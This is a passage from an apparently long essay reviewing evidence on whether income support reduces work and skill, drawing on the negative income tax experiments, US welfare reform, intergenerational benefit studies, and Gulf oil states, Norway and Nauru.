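| nothing | $22,200 | $22,200 |
| $10,000 | $27,200 | $24,200 |
| $20,000 | $32,200 | $26,200 |
| $30,000 | $37,200 | $30,000 |
| $44,400 | $44,400 | $44,400 |

If payments fall by 80 cents for each dollar earned, the family keeps a fifth of what it earns and the payments stop at $27,750. Lowering the rate to 50 cents lets the family keep half, but the payments then continue up to $44,400. A government that lowers the rate to encourage the poorest families to work will therefore bring better-off families into the scheme, who then have less reason to work than before.

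The first negative income tax experiment ran in New Jersey and Pennsylvania from 1968 to 1972, according to *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (2024). Others followed in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver, where 4,800 families enrolled. Canada ran a fifth in Manitoba. In each, researchers randomly chose some families to receive a guaranteed income, usually for three years, and left the rest with existing programmes.

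Families guaranteed an income worked less. *The negative income tax* (1981), an article in the US government's *Monthly Labor Review*, reported that husbands cut their hours by 1 to 8 percent and wives by between almost nothing and 55 percent, though the 55 percent figure may be a statistical fluke. Women who headed families cut theirs by 12 to 28 percent. Wives' percentages look large partly because many wives worked few hours to begin with. Working two fewer hours a week is a 20 percent cut for a wife who works ten hours, but a 5 percent cut for a husband who works 40.

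The response of young people matters more for the five-step argument, because many people learn to work in their first jobs. The political scientist Charles Murray later quoted a 43 percent drop in hours worked among young men in Seattle and Denver who had not started families. Some teenagers may have been studying instead, and researchers in New Jersey found that those in families with a guaranteed income were more likely to finish high school. But Price and Song report few systematic effects on children's schooling across the experiments.

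Analysts disagreed about whether these responses were large. The Senate Finance Committee's *Materials Related to Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978) included two readings of the New Jersey data. The government department in charge called the changes in work "generally quite small", while John Cogan of the Rand Corporation found a "large" withdrawal from work among white male heads of household.

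The data had two weaknesses. Families dropped out, and the original analysts in New Jersey discarded about half of those enrolled, including couples who separated and people who missed too many interviews. Families with a guarantee also had a reason to hide earnings, because reported earnings reduced their payments. In Seattle and Denver, adults with a guarantee appeared to work 12 percent fewer hours and earn $1,600 a year less. Price and Song note that correcting for hidden income reduces the fall in earnings to about $1,000.

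Restoring the discarded families has the opposite effect. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, recovered missing records from Canadian archives and used all the New Jersey data. They estimate that husbands worked 6 to 10 percent less in Denver, Manitoba and Pennsylvania, and that wives worked 21 to 22 percent less in Denver and about a third less in New Jersey and Manitoba. They set aside the results from Gary and Seattle, where the families with and without a guaranteed income had differed from the start. If they are right, economists had long understated the evidence for the first step of the argument, that provision lowers effort.

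The second step is less well supported. In Manitoba, wives who were guaranteed an income took part in more social activities and were more satisfied with how the couple shared housework. Riddell and Riddell also found that families did more work at home. These activities may be worthwhile, but nobody measured how demanding they were.

The experiments do not cleanly separate the income effect from the substitution effect, because most families received more money and also kept less of each dollar they earned. In Seattle and Denver, families offered larger guarantees cut their work more, while different withdrawal rates made no clear difference, which suggests that security itself had some effect. But among single parents already on welfare, whose benefits could shrink by nearly a dollar for every dollar earned, a lower withdrawal rate seems to have encouraged work. *Welfare versus Work under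 a Negative Income Tax* (Riddell and Riddell, 2021) found that such parents in Denver and Manitoba worked more with the guarantee than without it.

Politicians paid at least as much attention to marriage. Early analysts of the Seattle and Denver experiments reported that black and white couples guaranteed an income were about 40 percent more likely to split up. Researchers who reanalyzed the data for a 1986 conference found no consistent support for a large increase in breakups. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston published their work in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*. Riddell and Riddell trace the whole result to Seattle. By 1986, Congress had already rejected guaranteed income plans from Richard Nixon and Jimmy Carter.

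### Seattle and Denver families four decades later

A three-year experiment can show whether a few years of support have lasting effects, but not what happens after a lifetime of it. Price and Song traced families from Seattle and Denver through Social Security records up to 2013. The surviving files had no names, so Price and Song matched siblings' birthdays to official birth records. This worked for just under half of the parents in families with at least two children.

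Adults who had received the three-year guarantee worked and earned about as much as the others in the two years after it ended. If their skill or willingness to work had collapsed, it should have shown up then. But over the following decades, adults from guaranteed families earned an average of $1,800 (7.4 percent) less a year, and most of the gap opened between the ages of 50 and 60. These adults were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, although they were not significantly more likely to receive them or to die.

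Savings from the payments can't easily explain this, because adults lost about $3 of lifetime earnings for every extra dollar of benefits. Price and Song consider several other explanations, including lower wages after time out of work, a habit of leisure, and less embarrassment about claiming benefits. Wages did not fall measurably just after the experiment, which counts against a sudden loss of skill.

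A slower loss of skill is still possible. Price and Song (2018) suggested that changes of occupation might explain the lower earnings. The *Online Appendix* to their study (Price and Song, 2025) compares the jobs people held after the three-year guarantee ended. Those who had received the guarantee held jobs that required somewhat less reasoning, mathematics and language, by 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, and involved more repetitive work. This is one of the few signs from the American experiments that competence may have suffered. But it describes the demands of people's jobs, and some of them could have been capable of more demanding work.

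The experiment found little evidence that a guarantee changes people's attitudes. Women with and without one gave similar answers to ten questions about work. Men with a guarantee were slightly more likely to agree that a man who turns down full-time work loses his family's respect. Most men answered within about a year of enrolling, perhaps too soon for their views to change. Long-term rates of self-employment, a rough sign of initiative, also barely differed.

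Children whose families had the guarantee went on to work and earn about as much as other children from the experiment. Price and Song can rule out an average loss of more than $1,500 a year. Children whose parents had the guarantee for five years were 3.4 percentage points less likely to work in a given year than those whose parents had it for three. Price and Song advise caution because they tested so many subgroups that some differences would appear by chance. Still, if the result is real, a permanent guarantee may not have the same effects as a short one.

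### How long people stayed on welfare

The experiments tested a policy that Congress never adopted. The argument over AFDC itself was partly about whether families used it briefly or lived on it for years. In 1983, Mary Jo Bane and David Ellwood's *The Dynamics of Dependence* showed why people could disagree about this in good faith. It used a survey that had followed the same American families since 1968. About half of all spells on welfare ended within two years, but about half of the people on the rolls at any moment were in a spell that would last at least eight.

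Suppose that 100 families start on welfare each year. Ninety stay for one year and ten stay for ten years. Once this has gone on for a decade, the rolls contain one year's worth of short-stayers and ten years' worth of long-stayers:

| | New spells each year | Families on the rolls |
|---|---|---|
| One-year spells | 90 (90 percent) | 90 (47 percent) |
| Ten-year spells | 10 (10 percent) | 100 (53 percent) |

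A defender of welfare could correctly claim that nine in ten families who turn to it leave within a year, while a critic could point out that most families on the rolls at any given time are in ten-year spells, and that these long-term recipients get most of the money. The average new spell lasts 1.9 years, but the average family on the rolls is in a spell that lasts 5.7 years.

Many families also left welfare and came back. In *Targeting "Would-Be" Long-Term Recipients of AFDC* (1986), Ellwood added up repeat spells and estimated that about 30 percent of those who ever went on welfare would spend a total of eight years or more on it. This makes the defender's figure more misleading than it first appears.

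A long spell on welfare does not prove that welfare weakened the recipient. If half of a group of 100 recipients have a 50 percent chance of leaving each year, and the other half have a 10 percent chance, perhaps because they are ill or have very young children, then 30 percent of the group will leave in the first year. In the second year 24 percent of those remaining will leave, and in the third year 19 percent. The rate falls because the people most likely to leave go first, not because anyone has become less able to leave.

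### Murray, Mead and their critics

Murray thought welfare had changed people's behaviour for the worse. In *Losing Ground* (1984), he pointed out that poverty had fallen quickly in the 1950s and 1960s but stopped falling in the 1970s, although the government was spending far more on the poor. Meanwhile, young black men were leaving the labour force and more children were growing up with one parent. In a passage on the negative income tax that Price and Song quote, he asked whether welfare undermined the family and answered that "it does, and the effect is large".

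In *Losing Ground* (1984), Charles Murray illustrated how welfare changed poor people's choices with an imaginary couple, Harold and Phyllis, who have little education and are expecting a baby. In 1960 welfare pays too little to live on, and Phyllis will lose it if Harold moves in, so he takes a dull minimum-wage job and they marry. By 1970 benefits are higher, and the Supreme Court has stopped states from cutting off a mother because a man lives with her. If they stay unmarried, they can live together on her benefits and whatever he earns. Harold can now leave a job he dislikes, and in Murray's account he never builds up the work record that would have led to a better one.

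Harold and Phyllis have the same character in both years. Murray argued that sensible people respond to the rules they face, so his theory is mainly about the substitution effect and non-acquisition, and does not depend on any weakening of the will. As a thought experiment, he proposed abolishing all federal welfare and income support for people of working age.

Ellwood and Lawrence Summers replied in *Poverty in America* (1985) that the timing was wrong. Inflation had eroded welfare benefits since the early 1970s, yet single parenthood kept rising. Between 1972 and 1980, the share of American children living with a single mother rose from 14 percent to almost 20 percent, while the share on AFDC stayed near 12 percent. States with high benefits didn't have many more single mothers than states with low benefits. Ellwood and Summers attributed the end of progress against poverty to stagnant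 earnings. They also noted that most young men without children could not claim AFDC.

In *How Poor Are the Poor?* (1985), the sociologist Christopher Jencks argued that official poverty figures left out food stamps, medical care and housing aid, and that material poverty had fallen considerably since 1965 once these were counted. But he accepted that it was hard to help people in need without sometimes rewarding folly.

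These replies weaken Murray's explanation of the trends more than his claim about incentives. The experiments support him on the direction of the effect. But adults guaranteed an income in Seattle and Denver cut their hours by about 12 percent, although their payments were usually much larger than existing welfare benefits. It is therefore hard to blame ordinary benefits for transforming family life and work across the country.

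Lawrence Mead, another political scientist, thought that both sides overstated the role of incentives. In *Beyond Entitlement* (1986), he argued that most poor people already believed in work but that the government asked nothing of them in return for support. He compared offices of a federal work programme and found that offices requiring more of their clients to take part placed more of them in jobs, even after he adjusted for local conditions. Those offices may also have been better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

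Mead's remedy would raise employment through compulsion rather than initiative. Many mothers on welfare had more initiative than he or Murray allowed for. For *Making Ends Meet* (1997), Kathryn Edin and Laura Lein interviewed hundreds of low-income single mothers and examined their budgets line by line. Benefits covered only about three-fifths of what welfare families spent. Nearly all the mothers found the rest themselves, through unreported jobs, relatives, boyfriends and charities. They hid much of this from the welfare office, which would have cut their benefits, so they looked more passive in official records than they were.

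### The 1996 reform

Congress largely adopted Mead's approach in 1996. The new law replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which gave each state a fixed sum. It required states to move recipients into work and generally limited federally funded aid to five years in a lifetime. Several states had already tried similar rules.

The number of families on welfare fell from 4.4 million in August 1996, when President Clinton signed the welfare reform law, to about 2.2 million in 2000. Employment among never-married mothers rose from less than half in the early 1990s to about two-thirds. If long-term welfare had destroyed people's capacity to work, so many mothers could hardly have found and kept jobs within a few years. But the mothers who found work may have been the most capable, and their jobs were often badly paid.

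It is uncertain how much of this the law caused, because unemployment also fell, from 6.1 percent in 1994 to 4 percent in 2000, and Congress had expanded the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The EITC tops up the pay of low earners but gives nothing to people without earnings. The maximum credit for a family with two children rose from $1,511 in 1993 to $3,556 in 1996. The welfare rolls had started to shrink in 1994, before the federal law but after the economic recovery had begun.

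Jeffrey Grogger tried to separate these causes in *The Effects of Time Limits, the EITC, and Other Policy Changes* (2003). He compared families by the age of the youngest child, because time limits should matter most to mothers with young children, who have the best reason to save their five years of benefits. He attributed 7 percent of the rise in employment and about an eighth of the fall in welfare use to time limits, and thought the tax credit might have been the most important policy. Henrik Kleven disagreed in *The EITC and the Extensive Margin* (2019). He found little evidence that earlier or later expansions of the credit had raised employment, and argued that researchers had attributed the effects of welfare reform and the boom to it. The mothers' return to work is well established, but its cause is still in dispute.

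The effect on the poorest families is harder to measure. In *$2.00 a Day* (2015), Edin and Luke Shaefer estimated that the number of families with children living on less than $2 of cash per person a day had more than doubled since 1996, to about 1.5 million in 2011. Bruce Meyer and colleagues challenged such figures in *The Use and Misuse of Income Data and Extreme Poverty in the United States* (2019) by linking household survey answers to tax and benefit records. They concluded that more than 90 percent of those who seemed this poor were not, once food stamps, unreported income and savings were counted. Most of those who were still this poor after the correction were single people. The correction makes it less likely that extreme poverty rose sharply among families, though a mother with food stamps and no cash still has trouble paying rent.

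The 1996 law also allowed a direct test of whether people recover when support ends. It required officials to reassess disabled young people at 18 under the stricter standard for adults. Equitable Growth's *Does Supplemental Security Income inhibit success?* describes how the economist Manasi Deshpande used the change to study those who lost their benefits. In her paper, young people who turned 18 just after the rule took effect were much more likely to lose benefits than those who turned 18 just before. On average, those removed replaced only about a third of the lost benefits with earnings. Disability may explain much of the shortfall, so this is weak evidence that benefits had made them helpless. It does count against the hope that ending benefits is enough to make people self-supporting.

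### Benefits and gains passed to children

Congress stated in the 1996 welfare law that children born into families on welfare were three times as likely as other children to be on welfare as adults. This figure cannot show that welfare caused the difference, because parents also pass on poverty, poor health and bad schools. The fourth step of the five-step argument needs evidence that the support itself harms the next generation.

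The strongest such evidence comes from Norway, where Gordon Dahl, Andreas Kostøl and Magne Mogstad studied parents who had appealed after being refused disability benefits (*Family Welfare Cultures*, 2014). The appeals system assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so two similar parents could get different decisions by luck. When a parent won, an adult child was 6 percentage points more likely to be on disability benefits within five years, and 12 points more likely within ten.

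The Norwegian result applies to borderline cases, since a strict and a lenient judge would agree about the clear ones. It also does not necessarily show that the children had become less willing or able to work, because they might have learned from their parents how to apply. Price and Song favour this explanation, because the Norwegian study found no matching increase in other benefits and the parents in their own study did not pass on a tendency to claim disability benefits. A child who saw a parent receive a negative income tax would not have learned how to apply for disability benefits.

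Evidence from mothers' pensions, which American states and counties paid to poor mothers between 1911 and 1935, counts against the dependency argument. *The Long Term Impact of Cash Transfers to Poor Families* (Aizer, Eli and colleagues, 2016) compared the sons of mothers whom officials had accepted with the sons of those they had rejected. The sons of accepted mothers lived a year longer, had about a third of a year more schooling and earned more as adults. Officials tended to reject mothers who were slightly better off, so the comparison should, if anything, understate the benefit. The study left out daughters because their surnames usually changed when they married, so they could not be traced.

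Food stamps provide a larger test because the programme reached different American counties at different times between 1961 and 1975. *Is the Social Safety Net a Long-Term Investment?* (Bailey, Hoynes, Rossin-Slater and Walker, 2024) uses this staggered introduction to compare children who had access before the age of five with others who did not. Those with early access grew up to have more education, greater economic self-sufficiency and longer lives. The gains in education and self-sufficiency were small, at 6 and 3 percent of a standard deviation, but they are the opposite of what the fourth step predicts.

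Newer studies of American disability payments are less encouraging. Low-income families can qualify for these payments if a baby weighs less than 1,200 grams at birth. Hawkins, Hollrah and colleagues, in *The Long-Term Effects of Income for At-Risk Infants*, compared babies just above and below that line. The payments raised family income by about 27 percent in the first years, but the researchers found no improvement in the children's health or later education. In the published version, Hawkins and Hollrah report no improvement among older siblings either. Levere (2019), in *The Labor Market Consequences of Receiving Disability Benefits During Childhood*, studied children who qualified after the Supreme Court eased the rules in 1990, and found that longer eligibility lowered their total earnings up to age 30. Unlike the sons of mothers on pensions, young people who expect to lose a disability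 benefit if they earn more than a little have a reason to avoid work.

Supporters of work requirements see a pattern in these results. *It's not surprising that no strings attached cash didn't help kids*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research centre, argues that tax credits for working parents help children more reliably than aid without conditions. But food stamps and mothers' pensions also helped children, and neither was a wage subsidy. Families' need seems to explain the results at least as well as work does. A family short of food in 1920 or 1965 could use extra money to keep a child healthy and in school, while a family in Seattle in 1971 could usually claim other support if it had no income guarantee.

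## Citizens of oil states since 1970

Since the 1970s, the Gulf's six oil monarchies (Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, or UAE) have supported almost all their citizens, many of them in comfort. American welfare, by contrast, reached a minority of families and usually left them poor. Of the groups discussed so far, Gulf citizens come closest to being a whole people whose needs are met without effort, although they live beside millions of foreign workers who receive few of the same benefits.

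### Rentier state theory

The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the idea of a rentier state in 1970. *The State in Oil Rentier Economies* (Abdulla 1999) describes such a state's foreign income as having very little to do with the productive effort of society as a whole. Mahdavy's main example was Iran, and he worried mostly about its government, which could spend heavily without taxing people or making the rest of the economy more productive.

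In 1987 Beblawi and the political scientist Giacomo Luciani edited *The Rentier State*, which extended the idea to citizens. Beblawi thought it crucial that the money came from outside the country. An English landowner could do without farming skills only because his tenants had them, so the skills stayed in the country. But oil money can support a state in which hardly any citizen produces anything. Luciani added that a government gains when its people become more productive if it taxes production, but not if it only hands out money.

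Beblawi illustrates the break between work and reward with the Souk al-Manakh, an unofficial stock market in Kuwait. Buyers paid with cheques dated months ahead, at a premium of 50 to 200 percent a year. Someone who bought shares priced at 100 dinars at a premium of 100 percent owed 200 a year later. He could raise the money by buying more shares on credit and selling them at once for cash. This worked as long as everyone kept accepting the cheques. Young graduates left their jobs to trade. In July 1982 some dealers cashed their cheques early and the market collapsed. The government compensated "small" investors, including people owed as much as 2 million dinars ($6.75 million).

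These traders had initiative and put it into speculation because it was profitable and the government had already rescued the stock market once, in the 1970s. People in countries without oil have also left their jobs to trade during bubbles, so the episode is weak evidence for a mentality specific to oil states.

The theory makes one claim about incentives and another about character, and they lead to different predictions. If oil money only changes the rewards for work, citizens should behave differently soon after those rewards change. If it creates a habit of mind, they should keep avoiding demanding work for years after it becomes worthwhile. *Introduction and Overview* (2025), the opening chapter of a collection on Gulf careers that Annika Kropf and Mohamed Ramady first published in 2015, favours incentives. It points out that nobody could have survived in the Gulf before oil without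 working hard, and argues that people anywhere would respond to such an income in much the same way. But it also calls the mentality tenacious, partly because firms and ministries have built their routines around it.

### Why some rulers share the money

Oil revenue reaches citizens only if a government shares it. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and each had one ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, the rate was still 109.

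In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) argue that fear of revolution explains why some oil rulers spend on welfare and others do not. A ruler with oil gains little from healthy and educated workers, since his revenue does not depend on them, and educated citizens may organise against him. He will therefore tend to keep the money. He has a reason to share it when an organised movement with popular support threatens to take over the central government, as Marxist rebels did in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. Separatist movements do not have this effect, because better clinics rarely satisfy people who want their own state. Oil lets a ruler pay for both soldiers and clinics, which a poorer ruler often cannot do.

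Eibl and Hertog tested this across many countries. In oil states that faced a threat to the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil states that did not. Saudi Arabia fits the pattern. Hertog's *The political economy of reforms under Vision 2030* reports that in 1962, when Arab nationalism seemed to endanger the monarchy, Prince Faisal took up many of the opposition's economic demands in his ten-point programme.

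A ruler who provides for citizens to keep political calm has little reason to care how skilled they become. Government jobs serve this purpose well because officials can choose who gets them. Yet this kind of provision put more teenagers in school, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth step of the five-step argument unless they learned little there.

### State jobs and cheap foreign labour

Since the oil boom of 1973, most male citizens of the Gulf monarchies have been able to expect a government job sooner or later, according to Hertog's *The End of the Old Social Contract in the Gulf* (2023). These jobs are by far the main way oil money reaches them. In 2019 the Saudi government spent 504 billion riyals on public employees and 77 billion on social benefits. Hertog estimates that about 3.6 million Saudis held public jobs, roughly twice as many as worked for private firms.

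The public jobs are secure and pay better. He gives these average monthly wages for citizens (medians in Bahrain's case):

| Country and year | Government | Private firms | Government premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, 2022 (dinars) | 733 | 462 | 59 percent |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 (riyals) | 11,668 | 8,031 | 45 percent |
| UAE, 2009 (dirhams) | 16,940 | 13,550 | 25 percent |
| Kuwait, 2015 (dinars) | 1,481 | 1,269 | 17 percent |

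Part of the premium may reflect officials' age or education. But private employers have little reason to match government pay, because they can recruit abroad. *The GCC's National Employment Challenge* (Hertog 2014) reports that citizens in private firms earn at least twice as much as foreigners, and that much of the gap remains between people with similar schooling and jobs. Foreigners also work longer hours. Under the sponsorship system, many cannot change employers without permission, which makes them easier to control than citizens are. Foreigners often arrive with experience, so firms have also had less need to train anyone.

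Many young citizens therefore wait for a government post, a period that labour economists call "waithood". Waiting can be sensible. At the Saudi wages in the table, with a forty-year career and an interest rate of 5 percent, a young man who is certain of a post gains by waiting up to about six years for it, if his family can support him and he would otherwise spend his career in a private job. If the post is uncertain and he would take a private job after three years without one, the wait is worthwhile if his chance of getting the post is at least 42 percent. Shorter hours and better security in government would make him willing to wait longer. The Greek teachers on their waiting list made a similar calculation.

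The prospect of a government job also changes what young people study. If a ministry hires people for holding a degree, students have little reason to choose a hard technical subject over an easy one. Hertog observes that citizens often acquire formal education that private employers don't need. Schools can pass on this non-acquisition of skills. In Saudi Arabia, the government used teaching to create jobs, which often attracted weaker candidates.

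Saudis held most of the jobs in some demanding industries. Peck (2017) reports in *Can Hiring Quotas Work?* that they made up more than three-quarters of the workforce in finance and in oil and gas extraction in 2011, after officials had pressed those industries for years to hire them. They were scarcest in industries that needed manual labour or specialised skills, such as construction, farming and maintenance.

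### Surveys and school tests

To test the theory of a rentier mentality, Hertog analysed several Gulf surveys, including an unpublished one of Saudis' attitudes to work. In concrete decisions about their lives, many citizens made the choices the theory predicts. Yet a disproportionate share said they favoured hard work, competition and a small state. They were also unusually interested in politics, although Beblawi had expected people who pay no taxes to demand less of a say.

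Hertog suggests that governments may have taught citizens these values. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) describes a Saudi programme to promote hard work, ambition and entrepreneurship, which followed a similar effort in the UAE. In *Bedouins into Bourgeois* (2017), the political scientist Calvert Jones studied the Emirati campaign and found that it made young people more patriotic but also more convinced that they had a right to a government job. But official campaigns may not be needed to explain the survey answers, because *Debunking Myth* (2017), which used the World Values Survey, found a strong professed work ethic across the Arab world, where many countries have little oil.

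A Saudi who turns down a ministry job could earn almost a third less. He can sincerely believe in effort and still take the better offer, so the survey answers praising hard work fit an explanation based on incentives. They are weaker evidence against a rentier mentality, because people may tell interviewers what sounds respectable. In one poll, most young Saudis preferred to work no more than six hours a day.

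For a 2018 survey in Kuwait, Geoffrey Martin, then a doctoral student in political science, collected 414 responses from three universities and two banks. When he asked people whether they were lazy, 189 said yes and 218 said no. Nearly half admitted that they pretended to work at least some of the time. Nobody blamed low pay, and several complained of boredom or of colleagues who did nothing.

The sample was not representative, and Martin had no comparison group in another country, so nobody knows whether workers elsewhere would have sounded more industrious. His most useful finding is that foreigners, who made up 35 percent of the sample, gave much the same answers as Kuwaitis. Most of these foreigners were middle class, and they came from many different countries. If people who grew up elsewhere also end up pretending to work, the cause is probably in the offices. Some Kuwaitis told Martin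 that the state kept them dependent, for instance by banning university students from part-time jobs. Students under that rule miss early work experience even if they want it.

School tests measure skill more directly. In PISA, the tests of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Saudi pupils averaged 389 points in mathematics in 2022, compared with 472 across the OECD's mostly rich members. By the OECD's rough rule that 20 points equal a year of schooling, that gap put Saudi pupils about four years behind. Qatar scored 414 and the UAE 431.

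But Jordan scored 361 and Morocco 365, and neither has much oil. Saudi Arabia looks moderately successful compared with its neighbours but weak compared with countries of similar wealth. Neither comparison isolates the effect of provision, because Saudi Arabia had very little formal schooling before oil paid for it. The averages for Qatar and the UAE are also a poor measure of citizens' skills, since more than half of the pupils tested there come from immigrant families and score well above the rest. Pupils gain nothing from doing well, so a low score may partly reflect a lack of effort on the test.

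Girls outperform boys in several Gulf school systems, although both grow up on the same oil money. Natasha Ridge, in *Education and the Reverse Gender Divide in the Gulf States* (2014), links this partly to boys' access to army and police jobs that require little schooling. But girls also outperform boys in Jordan, so such jobs cannot be the whole explanation.

### When state jobs ran short

Populations grew faster than oil revenue, and oil prices fell sharply in 2014. Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia could no longer offer every young citizen a government job. *When rentier patronage breaks down* (Hertog, 2025) describes those who missed out as a new social class of "outsiders", who have to compete with cheap migrant workers while older citizens keep their government jobs.

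Many citizens without government jobs work for low pay. In 2022 more than a third of Bahrainis in private jobs earned less than 350 dinars ($930) a month. Most of the region's public protests in recent decades have been about economic grievances, and protesters typically asked for government jobs or for help in getting better-paid private ones. Some labour organisations also began to support migrant workers' rights, partly out of self-interest, because a firm that cannot underpay foreigners has more reason to hire citizens. Citizens without government jobs have thus shown plenty of political initiative, although rentier theory would predict their demand for more of those jobs.

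Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat programme of 2011 tried to move citizens into private firms by setting quotas for Saudi employees and penalising firms that fell short. The quotas varied with a firm's industry and size. At the time, 74 percent of private firms employed no Saudis. Peck used government records to compare firms just below their quotas with firms just above them, and made a rougher estimate of the programme's total effect. Over 16 months, the quotas added about 63,000 Saudi workers to existing firms, but they also caused about 11,000 firms to close and cut total employment by 948,000.

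The headcount may also exaggerate how many Saudis were working. Hertog describes "phantom employment", in which firms paid citizens to appear on the books without working. The policy was meant to end dependence on the state, but it made some people dependent on employers who did not want them to work. Boston University's *The Costs of Using Quotas to Nationalize the Labor Force* casts doubt on whether the higher Saudi share would survive without the quotas.

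In 2016 the Saudi government launched Vision 2030, a plan to reduce the country's reliance on oil. The government raised energy prices, introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled the rate in 2020. Private employment changed little at first. About 1.86 million Saudis held jobs under private social security rules in early 2017, and 1.87 million in early 2020. By the end of 2024 the number had risen to roughly 2.4 million, according to official counts. Hertog reports that once the government stopped hiring freely, Saudis began to accept lower wages, and service jobs that they would have shunned a few years earlier.

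The change was greater among women. About 17 percent of Saudi women were working or looking for work in 2017. The share rose to about 36 percent in early 2025, with a slight fall later that year. The statistics office revised its methods between 2017 and 2025, so the exact increase is uncertain, but it was large.

Saudi women did not develop a lasting habit of idleness. The law had required firms to give them separate workspaces and entrances, which made them expensive to hire. The government relaxed such rules, let women drive from 2018 and banned sex discrimination in employment in 2019. Family opinion also affected whether women worked. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in Riyadh supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. They told a randomly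 chosen half of the men the true figure. Of these men, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the others, and several months later their wives were more likely to have applied for jobs.

Such quick responses would be surprising if provision had destroyed the will to work. They are weaker evidence about competence, because many of the new jobs are in shops and offices, and no study has compared how well Saudis do them with how well they would have done them a generation earlier. Output per worker in Saudi Arabia has stagnated for decades, but the figure includes millions of low-paid foreigners, so it doesn't measure citizens' skill either.

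### Norway and Nauru

Norway found oil in 1969 and became one of the world's largest exporters. In 2023 about three-quarters of Norwegians aged 15 to 64 had jobs, compared with about 70 percent across the OECD. In the OECD's tests of adults that year, more than 50 years after the discovery, Norwegians averaged 281 points for literacy and 285 for numeracy, above the OECD averages of 260 and 263.

Norway already had universal schooling, a large merchant fleet and a hydroelectric industry before its first oil arrived. The government required foreign oil companies to train Norwegians and share their technology. Since the 1990s it has put most of its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and under a rule from 2001 it aims to spend only the fund's expected yearly return. Citizens receive no cheque from the fund. It pays for roughly a fifth of the government's budget, and heavy taxes on work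 and spending pay for much of the rest.

Norway is a weak test of what happens when people's needs are fully met, because a Norwegian without a job still has to look for one or show that he cannot work. But it does show that state employment is not harmful in itself. About 30 percent of Norwegian workers are public employees, one of the highest shares in the OECD. Their pay is generally no better than in private firms, and public bodies hire them to do work that is needed, so graduates have little reason to spend years waiting for a post.

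Some Norwegians nonetheless think oil has softened the country. The economist Martin Bech Holte argued in *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The Country That Became Too Rich", 2025) that easy money had encouraged waste and weakened the incentive to work. Norway's sickness absence is among the highest in Europe, and about a tenth of working-age adults receive disability benefits. Its PISA mathematics score fell from 501 in 2018 to 468 in 2022. The disability figures are a fair reason for concern, although generous sick pay could explain them without oil. The test scores are weak evidence against oil, since Iceland has none and its score fell further.

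Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, became independent in 1968 and soon took over the mining of its phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser. By the mid-1970s its income per head was among the highest in the world. Nauruans paid no income tax, received free schooling and medical care, and often worked for the government. Australians filled many skilled posts, while workers from China and other Pacific islands did most of the digging.

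Then Nauru's phosphate began to run out. The government's trust fund was worth more than A$1 billion around 1990 but lost most of its value through bad investments, fraud and borrowing to cover the budget. The investments included a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. In 2004 receivers took over Nauru's properties in Australia, and the government struggled to pay its staff. Helen Hughes, an Australian economist, argued in *From Riches to Rags* (2004) that careful investment would have left Nauruans comfortably off.

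Nauru is the closest real example of the last step of the five-step argument. When the money ran out, its citizens could not run a modern economy by themselves. But they had never acquired the skills to do so, and effortless provision was only one of the reasons. The mining company had imported its labour since 1907, decades before most Nauruans had any wealth, and colonial administrators had given Nauruans little part in skilled work. Mining had also ruined about four-fifths of the island, so even expert farmers would have had almost nowhere to farm. Many households did go back to fishing for food. Nauru later found new outside income from fishing licences and from Australia's payments to hold asylum seekers there, so it is impossible to know what its people would have learned to do without that income.

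### The windfall and the way governments share it

Comparing Kuwait with the UAE helps separate the effect of oil money from the effect of how governments distribute it. In 2014 the two had similar oil income, and Kuwait had only slightly more citizens. Kuwait paid a permanent wage subsidy to citizens in private jobs, while most of its neighbours offered only temporary ones. Almost 60,000 Kuwaitis, about a fifth of those employed, worked for private firms, nearly three times the number of Emiratis who did. According to Hertog, the subsidy arguably explains the difference. The small gap between public and private pay in Kuwait is consistent with this explanation.

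Governments without much oil have produced similar behaviour by offering similar jobs. Beblawi described a huge and unproductive civil service in Egypt, where outside income came largely from aid, the Suez Canal and workers abroad. Malik argues in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* that research has overstated the role of oil and should also consider aid, remittances and the favours that governments create by manipulating the economy. Weak institutions may also contribute to the harm. Farzanegan compared 76 countries and concluded that oil income makes people less patient by weakening governance. A comparison between countries cannot rule out other causes, but if the conclusion is right, it would help to explain why Norwegians have done better.

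The windfall still matters because without it, Gulf governments could not have paid so many people so well, and fewer families could have supported a son through years of waiting for a government job. It also makes the evidence from recent reforms harder to interpret, since Saudi families lost purchasing power to new taxes and higher energy prices in the same years that government hiring slowed. Some people may have taken private jobs because they were poorer (an income effect), and others because government jobs had become harder to get.

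No study has measured exactly how much of citizens' avoidance of private work is due to oil wealth itself and how much to the way it is distributed. Distribution probably explains most of it, because citizens' behaviour has varied so much with pay gaps, hiring and employment law. Wealth itself probably had an effect like that of the American guaranteed incomes, leading people to work somewhat less and hold out for better jobs. Less is known about the effect on skill. Government jobs plainly reduced the reward for learning what private firms need, but the test scores cannot show how much citizens would have learned without oil.

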